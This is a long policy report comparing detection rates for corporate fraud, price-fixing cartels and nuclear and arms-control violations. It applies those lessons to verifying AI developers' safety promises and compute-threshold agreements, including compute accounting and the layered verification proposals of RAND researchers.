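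There is less direct evidence on companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, such as consistent inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and the results varied between studies. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. An earlier review by several of the same researchers found that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies' offending across ten studies, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates research on crime. But all ten studies were cross-sectional, which makes it hard to separate the effect of punishment from authorities' tendency to punish where offending is worst.

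### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

A count of known offences does not show how many went undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004, all of which had come to light. They later estimated how many had gone undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed US companies.

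Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001. Suspicion spread to Andersen's other clients. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar frauds. The economists studied 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, and counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way when the scrutiny began, so it could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

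Suppose that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The normal chance of detection is then a simple ratio:

P(caught) = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If investigators exposed fraud at 6% of the former clients but at only 2% of other companies, for example, the normal chance of detection would be one in three. The actual estimates depend on what counts as fraud:

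| Measure of fraud | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts that companies had to correct, apart from clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Pooling all four measures gives 0.38. The economists preferred to use only the first two rows, which gives 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). New auditors are well placed to find false accounts, but they could easily miss other offences that lead to shareholder lawsuits, such as price fixing.

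The evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. Before the collapse, they looked no more fraudulent than other companies on eight measures, and from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of detected fraud. It is less likely that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 80% of the former clients' frauds, the normal chance of detection would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26%. One in three is therefore closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. In Zakolyukina's 2018 model of how chief executives manipulate accounts, the estimated chance was only 6%. "Fraud" is also used loosely here, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court ruled on whether the companies meant to deceive.

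To deter a violation, a sanction has to exceed three times the gain if the chance of detection is one in three, and about 17 times the gain if the chance is 6%. For fraud, much of the penalty comes from the market. Karpoff and colleagues (2008) estimated that an exposed company loses about 25% of its share value, almost entirely because investors, customers and suppliers no longer deal with it on the same terms. For a company worth $100 billion, a one-in-three chance of that loss means an expected loss of about $8 billion, far more than any fine under the American AI laws. A broken safety promise might cost a developer less, because fraud hurts the same investors and customers who then punish the company, whereas a skipped safety test may mainly endanger other people.

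### Why the cartel figures mislead

Price-fixing cartels are a natural comparison for covert AI projects, because their members may have to keep a secret for years. Economists have estimated a yearly detection rate from how long known cartels lasted. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...* lists the best-known estimates, by Bryant and Eckard (1991) for the United States, Combe and colleagues (2008) for the European Union and Ivaldi and colleagues (2015) for developing countries. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) adds another.

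| Cartels studied | Period | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 184 convictions in the United States | 1961–1988 | 13% to 17% |
| 86 convictions by the European Commission | 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| More than 200 cartels in over 20 developing countries | 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Cartels detected in Spain | 2011–2018 | 10.7% |

Many authors have taken these figures to mean that authorities catch about 15% of cartels each year. Harrington and Wei show that this is a mistake, one that Harrington admits to having made in earlier work. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because it falls apart by itself, and data on duration cannot separate the two. If d is the yearly chance of discovery and c the yearly chance of collapse, the data reveal only

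yearly chance of ending = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − d)

A 15% yearly chance of ending is consistent with very different detection rates. The authorities eventually catch only a fifth of all cartels if the yearly chance of discovery is 3% and that of collapse is about 12%, but four-fifths if the two chances are swapped. Both results assume that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one. The published rates are therefore upper limits on the yearly chance of being caught, and they don't show what share of cartels escape for good.

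Caught cartels may also be atypical. The data include too many cartels that are easy to discover, which tend to be short-lived, and too few unstable ones, because many collapse before anyone finds them. The first bias lowers the average life of caught cartels and the second raises it. Harrington and Wei found that the net effect is modest, and that the average could overstate the true figure by up to 10% or understate it by up to 15%. Their own estimate, for American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, is a 17% yearly chance of collapse, discovery or both.

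Ormosi (2014) estimated the chance of detection with a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. They tag some animals, release them and count how many of them turn up in the next catch. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission had caught in a cartel as tagged animals and looked for them in later cases. The estimated yearly chance of detection was usually between 10% and 20%. García-Verdugo and colleagues point out that this too is an upper limit, since it relies on companies that the authorities had already caught.

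### Who finds the wrongdoing

Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles on each of their 216 fraud cases to identify who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. The researchers credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the whistleblower.

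Employees and industry regulators have an advantage over outside investigators because they come across evidence in their normal work. Money also encourages people to report fraud. Under a US law on fraud against the government, people who report it can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

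Among employees who spoke up and whose names became known, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, made a difference. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The Enron scandal had also frightened auditors, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. These figures exclude any fraud that a company's board discovered and stopped before it became public.

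### Rewarding companies that confess

Competition authorities also use leniency programmes to turn cartel members against one another. The first company to confess can escape punishment entirely if it meets certain conditions, while the others still face fines and, in the United States, possible prison for their managers. In theory, each member therefore rushes to confess before another does. The US Justice Department calls leniency its most important investigative tool for detecting cartels.

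The timing of confessions suggests a more limited role for leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) estimated that 80% to 90% of American applications arrive after the Justice Department has opened an investigation. This figure rests on interviews with defence lawyers because the department keeps applicants' identities confidential. In Europe, where official records are available, *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) found that 184 of 338 applications between 1996 and 2014, or 54%, came after an investigation had opened. Successive applications in the same cartel were about 32 weeks apart on average, which suggests little rush to confess before other members.

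Leniency can still uncover cartels that nobody was investigating. In Zhou's data, 44% of leniency applications from cartels with overlapping members came within six months of a raid on one of the related cartels, which suggests that one investigation leads companies to confess to other offences. The programme's design also matters. In 2002 the European Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first company to come forward with evidence before an investigation, and the share of detected cartels in which a company confessed at that stage nearly tripled from 24%. Miller (2009) analysed 20 years of US cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* and found patterns consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

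A leniency programme needs several guilty parties who fear that another will confess first. A cartel always has them, but an AI developer can break its own safety promise alone. Leniency would be more useful if several developers secretly agreed to ignore a shared limit, or if a data-centre operator helped hide a training run.

### How much harm enforcement prevents

Low detection rates do not show that enforcement has failed, since the best result is an offence that nobody commits. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, tried to measure this invisible success. If the law deters a share ω of potential cartels, and the authorities detect a share σ of those that form anyway, the detected share of all potential cartels is

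(1 − ω) × σ

An authority that detects 10% of potential cartels might be very weak, deterring none and catching only that 10%, or excellent, deterring the other 90% and catching every cartel that forms.

To tell these possibilities apart, the three economists compared overcharges, the amounts by which cartels raise prices. They compared 1,107 overcharges by illegal cartels with 390 by legal ones, from times and places that allowed price fixing. They used the legal cartels to estimate what companies would do if no law stopped them. Very high overcharges were noticeably rarer among the known illegal cartels, so either the law had deterred many of the worst cartels or the worst cartels were better at hiding.

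Davies and colleagues assumed that the authorities are at least as likely to detect a very harmful cartel as a moderately harmful one, because steep price rises draw complaints. If so, deterrence must explain much of the gap, and they calculated that it prevents at least 48% of all potential harm. In their simulations, the law typically deterred about two-thirds of the harm, while 24% went undetected and the authorities detected 7%. The 48% minimum does not depend on the disputed yearly detection rates, but the split between detected and undetected harm does. Without the assumption about very harmful cartels, the simulations' low-end estimate of deterred harm falls from 53% to 24%.

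That assumption is doubtful for AI. The most harmful cartels raise prices the most, so their customers have the most reason to complain. The most dangerous breach of an AI promise could be a project with no customers to complain, and its developer would have every reason to hide it. Deterring cartels also depends on heavy penalties. Managers in the United States can go to prison for price fixing, while California and New York rely on civil fines to enforce their AI laws.

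### What is different about AI developers

The AI industry has very few firms. The Andersen study covered more than 2,700 large companies, whereas only about a dozen AI developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A regulator could examine all of them every year. But with so few firms and cases, it may be a long time before anyone can estimate a detection rate for AI as economists have for fraud.

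Skilled AI staff can move between rival companies, and they take what they know with them. An employee with other job offers also has less to fear from being fired than most of the whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study. But employees who own shares in the developer could lose money by exposing it, and a future employer may be wary of someone who reported their last one.

Secrecy makes detection harder. A cartel's customers see its prices, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts. A developer that trains or uses a model entirely in-house gives outsiders no comparable information. It can also limit knowledge of a project to a small team, so fewer people could report it.

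Intense press attention should make AI companies' violations easier to detect, since journalists play their largest part in exposing the biggest frauds. They can easily notice when a famous model has no safety report, but they usually need a source or a leaked document to find a hidden project. The detection rate for fraud or cartels is therefore probably too low an estimate for a missing report and too high for a project that only a few people know about.

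## How much detection have arms control agreements needed?

Like a company, a government that breaks an arms control treaty can limit the work to a few people, and it has harsher ways of silencing anyone who might talk. States that sign such treaties therefore have to decide how likely they must be to catch a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has given the most detailed answer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to build any. IAEA inspectors check that these states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks are known as safeguards.

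### How the IAEA puts numbers on detection

The standard safeguards agreement calls for "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence "by the risk of early detection". It does not specify how much material is significant, how early detection must come, or how large the risk must be. The IAEA has since set a number for each.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to discover a sudden diversion. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The timeliness goals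 come from the 2001 edition and apply to states that the agency has not yet cleared of having undeclared material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds or unused fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
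| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They choose a detection probability, usually 20%, 50% or 90%, and work out how many items to check at random. If N is the number of items, D the number that a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, the sample size is

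n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose a store holds 200 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the emptied cans (β = 0.1) must check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) cans, which rounds up to 88. They need to check 32 cans for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

The formula assumes that the instruments never miss an empty can. If they detect an empty can only 80% of the time, checking 88 cans gives an overall detection probability of about 83%. The state could also take 1 kg from each of eight cans. Inspectors would then be more likely to pick a tampered can, but they would need a more precise instrument to notice that half its plutonium was missing.

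Cameras and seals increase the chance of detection, but the IAEA acknowledged in *IAEA Safeguards* (1983) that it had no satisfactory way to calculate by how much. It also could not know how a government perceived the risk, or what penalties other states would impose. In the deterrence condition, the agency influences p but has little control over S and none over g. The IAEA still calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

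### The case that detection comes too late

A state that empties its four cans the day after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb parts in one to three weeks. Inspectors would still have a 90% chance of discovering the theft at the next inspection, about four weeks after it happened, but that would be too late to stop the state from making the parts.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) criticizes the IAEA for aiming to detect missing metal within a month when the metal could be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days because American scientists in 1945 had needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. He argued that even detection within ten days would leave the IAEA's staff too little time to report to its governing board, and diplomats no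 time to act. The agency also inspected less often than its own goals required, because it was short of money and member states resisted.

Cochran also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. If 1 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, the state in the example has to tamper with only one can. Inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 cans for a 90% chance of finding it.

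Measurement errors make it hard to detect missing plutonium at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Cochran put the uncertainty at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that separates 800 kg a year could therefore lose 4 to 8 kg within the margin of error, and some commercial plants are ten times larger.

The IAEA had answered some of these points in advance. Its conversion times assume that a state has everything else ready, which few would. A full stocktaking requires shutting the plant down and cleaning it out, and often takes longer than ten days, so a plant that did one every ten days could not produce anything. Between stocktakings, the agency relied on cameras, seals, partial counts and sometimes resident inspectors. It also thought a sudden diversion unlikely, because the state would know that the next stocktaking would expose it. But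 the prospect of exposure would deter a state less if it needed secrecy for only a few weeks.

Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and should not run enrichment plants. This would keep the material out of their reach instead of relying on detection. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often inspectors meet the goals today. According to the FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met them.

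### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Better checks at declared sites give a cheating state more reason to work elsewhere. In 1983 IAEA inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, and the agency believed that no state would grant them that right. It expected national intelligence services to notice any significant secret plant. The publication that set out these views also described Iraq, whose nuclear research centre Israel had bombed in 1981, as abiding by its safeguards obligations.

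After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts that safeguards had largely missed it, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) says that American intelligence had too. Iraq went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

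The overall chance of detecting a violation may be much lower than the detection rate at declared sites. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 90% of violations at declared sites and 20% of those elsewhere. If nine out of ten violations occur at undeclared sites, the overall chance of detection is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some changes under its existing powers. For example, inspectors began collecting dust from places they already visited, because tiny particles can reveal what a plant has been enriching. Other changes needed states' consent. States that accept the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 report much more about their nuclear industries, including their uranium mines, and open more places to inspectors. In 1999 the agency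 concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state was in peaceful use.

Secret nuclear plants remain hard to find. Cochran cited an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts. Allison and Herzog list four clear cases of secret programmes that have come to light since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. As with cartels, the known cases do not show how many others went undetected.

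### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not investigate at the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,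 acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other governments noticed a sign of the breach within about a year of the accident but needed another decade to prove it.

Inspections might not have settled the matter, because biological weapons work looks much like ordinary industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons agents. Nuclear material, by contrast, gives off radiation that instruments can measure. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system to the convention but failed amid disputes over commercial secrets, defence research and export controls.

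### Catching the breaches that matter

American governments have not insisted on catching every violation of an arms treaty. In 1988, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Verification could miss a few hidden missiles, as long as it would detect a force large enough to change the outcome of a war.

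The required detection rate therefore depends on the critical time, which differs from one treaty to another. Suppose that monitors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. If a state needs ten years to build enough hidden missiles to gain an advantage, the chance of catching the programme in time is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If one hidden weapon is enough and takes a month to build, the same monitoring has less than a 2% chance of catching the programme in time.

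How much detection an agreement needs also depends on where it sets the limit. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

Large warships were easy to monitor. The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the world wars, limited their size, number and guns without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. Britain's naval command accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits because it expected them to notice large ones.

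How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist, Daley notes. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

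Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state caught trying. A standard of "effective" verification allows this kind of dispute, because the two sides can agree on the physics and still disagree about which risks matter.

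### When inspections expose too much

Even if better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse it because the access needed to prove compliance can also show a rival how to defeat them.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that rewards it for not doing so. Ignoring the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the deal if

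[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is the benefit of the deal. The state loses S if the other side detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that a successful attempt becomes visible at once.

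If λ = 10%, S = 20 and k = 1, a 17% chance of detection is enough to sustain the deal when the gain from arming is 60, but the chance has to be 67% when the gain is 150. If satellites and spies alone would detect 25% of attempts, the two states could agree to a limit without inspections when the gain is 60, but would need inspections when it is 150.

Inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If inspections reach that point at a detection rate of 50%, no level of access can satisfy both states when the gain is 150. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can increase monitoring until cheating is no longer worthwhile. The model assumes no false alarms.

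By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 invasion.

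Between the world wars, fear of what inspections would reveal blocked limits on armies and air forces. The limits would have needed inspections because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain worried that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count from a distance. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreements after satellites had given each side a better view of the other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its most sensitive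 sites. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected.

Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because states refuse the access that would reassure the hawks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, since a government that dislikes a treaty can always say that inspections would endanger its secrets. But Iraq resisted inspections when it had no active programme to hide, even though resisting did it great harm, which supports Coe and Vaynman's account.

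### What happens after detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Much of the debate on disarmament then was about how to detect violations. Iklé argued that a government planning to cheat would also consider how other countries would respond if they detected it. The evidence might be ambiguous, allies might prefer to ignore it, and voters might not want to pay for rearmament. If the cheating government expected no effective response, good detection would not deter it.

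Germany gained a concession in 1935 after violating the Treaty of Versailles in a way that was certain to be detected. In March it openly announced an air force and conscription, both of which the treaty forbade. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy more than a third the size of Britain's.

The IAEA recognised the same problem in 1983, when it wrote that detection might mean little to a state that expected no effective sanctions. Its governing board can demand that a state correct a violation, and it can suspend technical help to that state and report the case to the Security Council. The council can then impose sanctions or order military action (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). But states are very reluctant to commit to particular penalties in advance, so a government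 considering a violation has to guess what the penalty would be.

The known nuclear cases have ended differently. Israel destroyed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has nuclear weapons.

A government that has proof of a violation may also have reasons not to publish it. Publication may reveal how the government obtained the proof, and so lose it the source. It may also convince other states that cheating is common, which would weaken their reasons to comply. Some violations that intelligence services detect may therefore stay secret and go unpunished.

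### Do these lessons carry over to AI?

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applied this history to AI in August 2026 on the website War on the Rocks. He considered an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Each side could still build more powerful models but would give the other some warning.

A large training cluster is like a missile silo in that outsiders can see much of what it needs, including thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. It is also like a fermenter, because the same machines can serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and an army. To verify that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories and network records, but these could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its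 weak points are.

Daley's main claim is that the problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools may speed up this cycle, because software that finds a hidden training run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from that data, including records collected years earlier.

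The 1987 missile treaty suggests that negotiators can sometimes escape the cycle by limiting what inspectors see. Daley proposes something similar for AI, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks of other information in a few limited tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. Missiles also stay the same size, whereas more efficient training methods can make a model below the threshold as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to catch.

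Detecting violations in time may be harder for AI than for warships. Daley argues that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for resolving suspicions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the detection methods for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long.

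A more basic difference is in what the states want. Some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to reveal its progress, however well the monitoring protected its secrets. Daley's proposal assumes that both governments doubt they could keep such a lead.

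### Is hiding or detecting improving faster?

Detection that is adequate today may not stay adequate. Allison and Herzog modelled this for nuclear weapons. AI, 3D printing and simulation could help a state hide its work, while satellites and data analysis help others find it. Their model starts with a score of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. The chance of detection depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10%.

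In the model, concealment improves steadily, at one of three speeds. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. The ordinary case has two modest detection upgrades, in years three and seven, and the ambitious case has three large ones, in years one, three and six. In one version, states attempt secret programmes at a constant rate of 5% a year. In another, they try up to four times as often once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table shows the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within ten years, calculated from the model's results.

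| Concealment score initially doubles about every | Ordinary upgrades, constant attempts | Ambitious upgrades, constant attempts | Ordinary upgrades, rising attempts | Ambitious upgrades, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The scores and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Some assumptions favour detection. By the model's formula, a secret programme today has a more than 99.99% chance of discovery, far above the 90% that the IAEA aims for even at declared sites. The best result in the table also depends on the ten-year limit. If concealment kept doubling every 36 months and there were no further upgrades, concealment would overtake detection about four months after the period ends.

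In the model, early investment reduces the risk more than late investment. When concealment improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size. When concealment improves at the fastest speed, however, even the ambitious programme barely reduces the risk unless it also leads to fewer attempts. For that case, Allison and Herzog recommend controlling the technology itself, such as through export restrictions and limits on access to model weights, and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

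## Would anyone notice a training run above a compute threshold?

Training a model large enough to come under the AI laws usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a building that needs megawatts of power. Outsiders should find such a run easier to detect than a secret centrifuge plant. But AI chips do much the same arithmetic when they train a model as when they answer customers' questions, so an observer who has found the building still doesn't know whether a run inside it has crossed a threshold.

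### How to count training computation

The total amount of computation, C, is the product of four numbers:

C = N × R × u × t

N is the number of chips, R is the most operations one chip can do per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and t is the length of the run in seconds. Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of measurement. It can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, and the examples here assume 40%.

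Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) = 6.2 × 10^25 operations

That is six times the European threshold of 10^25 and 62% of the 10^26 in California's SB 53. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach each threshold.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^25 (European Union) | Time to 10^26 (California) |
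|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 146 days |
| 100,000 | 35 hours | 15 days |

All these times double if the developer uses 16-bit numbers, which the H100 handles at half the speed. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. At that price, 10,000 of them cost about $400 million, which many companies and most governments could afford.

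### What regulators learn today

To calculate a run's total compute, a regulator needs the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run, all of which are in the developer's own records. European law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of realising that a run will cross the threshold, but the Commission has to rely on the developer for both that date and the total. California requires no such notice. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

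Outsiders can also estimate the total from the finished model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text, a typical model does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. The total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^25 operations, close to the run in the example. But many developers publish neither number, and if a developer only uses the model internally, outsiders may not know it exists.

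The Commission can demand documents, but it needs some reason to ask for them, such as the release of an impressive model. If a developer trains a model only for internal use, its own notification may be the only sign of the run unless someone inside talks.

### Checking a declared data centre

Researchers have proposed ways for an inspector to check the total without taking the developer's word for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. According to the paper, inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres.

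Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of checks:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing, and a state may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
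| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | Researchers have yet to solve several technical problems, and states would have to build the trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
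| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and together they would cover one another's gaps. If each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and they worked independently, at least one of the six would expose it 95% of the time. Today, states have only the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. With three layers at 40% each, the chance of exposure falls to 78%, and even that is probably too high, because the three are not really independent. A small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews,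 and would leave less for intelligence agencies to pick up.

The technical layers support compute accounting, a method that resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it would work. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors check samples of it. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

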